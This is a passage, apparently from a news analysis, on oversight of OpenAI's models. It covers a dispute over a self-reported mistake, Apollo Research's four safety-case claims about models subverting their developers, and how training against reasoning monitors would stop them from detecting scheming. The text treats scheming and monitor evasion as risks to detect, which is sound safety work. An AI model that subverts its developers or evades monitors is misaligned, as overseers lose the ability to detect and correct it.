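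Schoen complained that the burden of proof had been inverted. Nanda replied that outsiders could demonstrate obfuscation, but this is difficult with a closed model. Redwood Research's review shows how much depends on trust, even when a company reports its own mistake. OpenAI's case looks very reasonable if readers assume that the missing information supports the company, but Redwood considers it "absolutely not convincing" if they assume that the company selected its evidence to persuade them.

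Safety cases would place the burden on the developer. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a safety testing organisation lists four claims that developers must be able to make confidently in order to continue safely:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests find no tendency towards subversion.
- The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
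- Monitors would detect reasoning about subversion.

A company that trained against its monitors would find the last claim much harder to support, because it would have to show not only clean readings but also that the monitors still worked.

Apollo, one of the four assessors that OpenAI signed in November, will examine these claims with access to some training data and records of training interventions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which include keeping reasoning away from graders.
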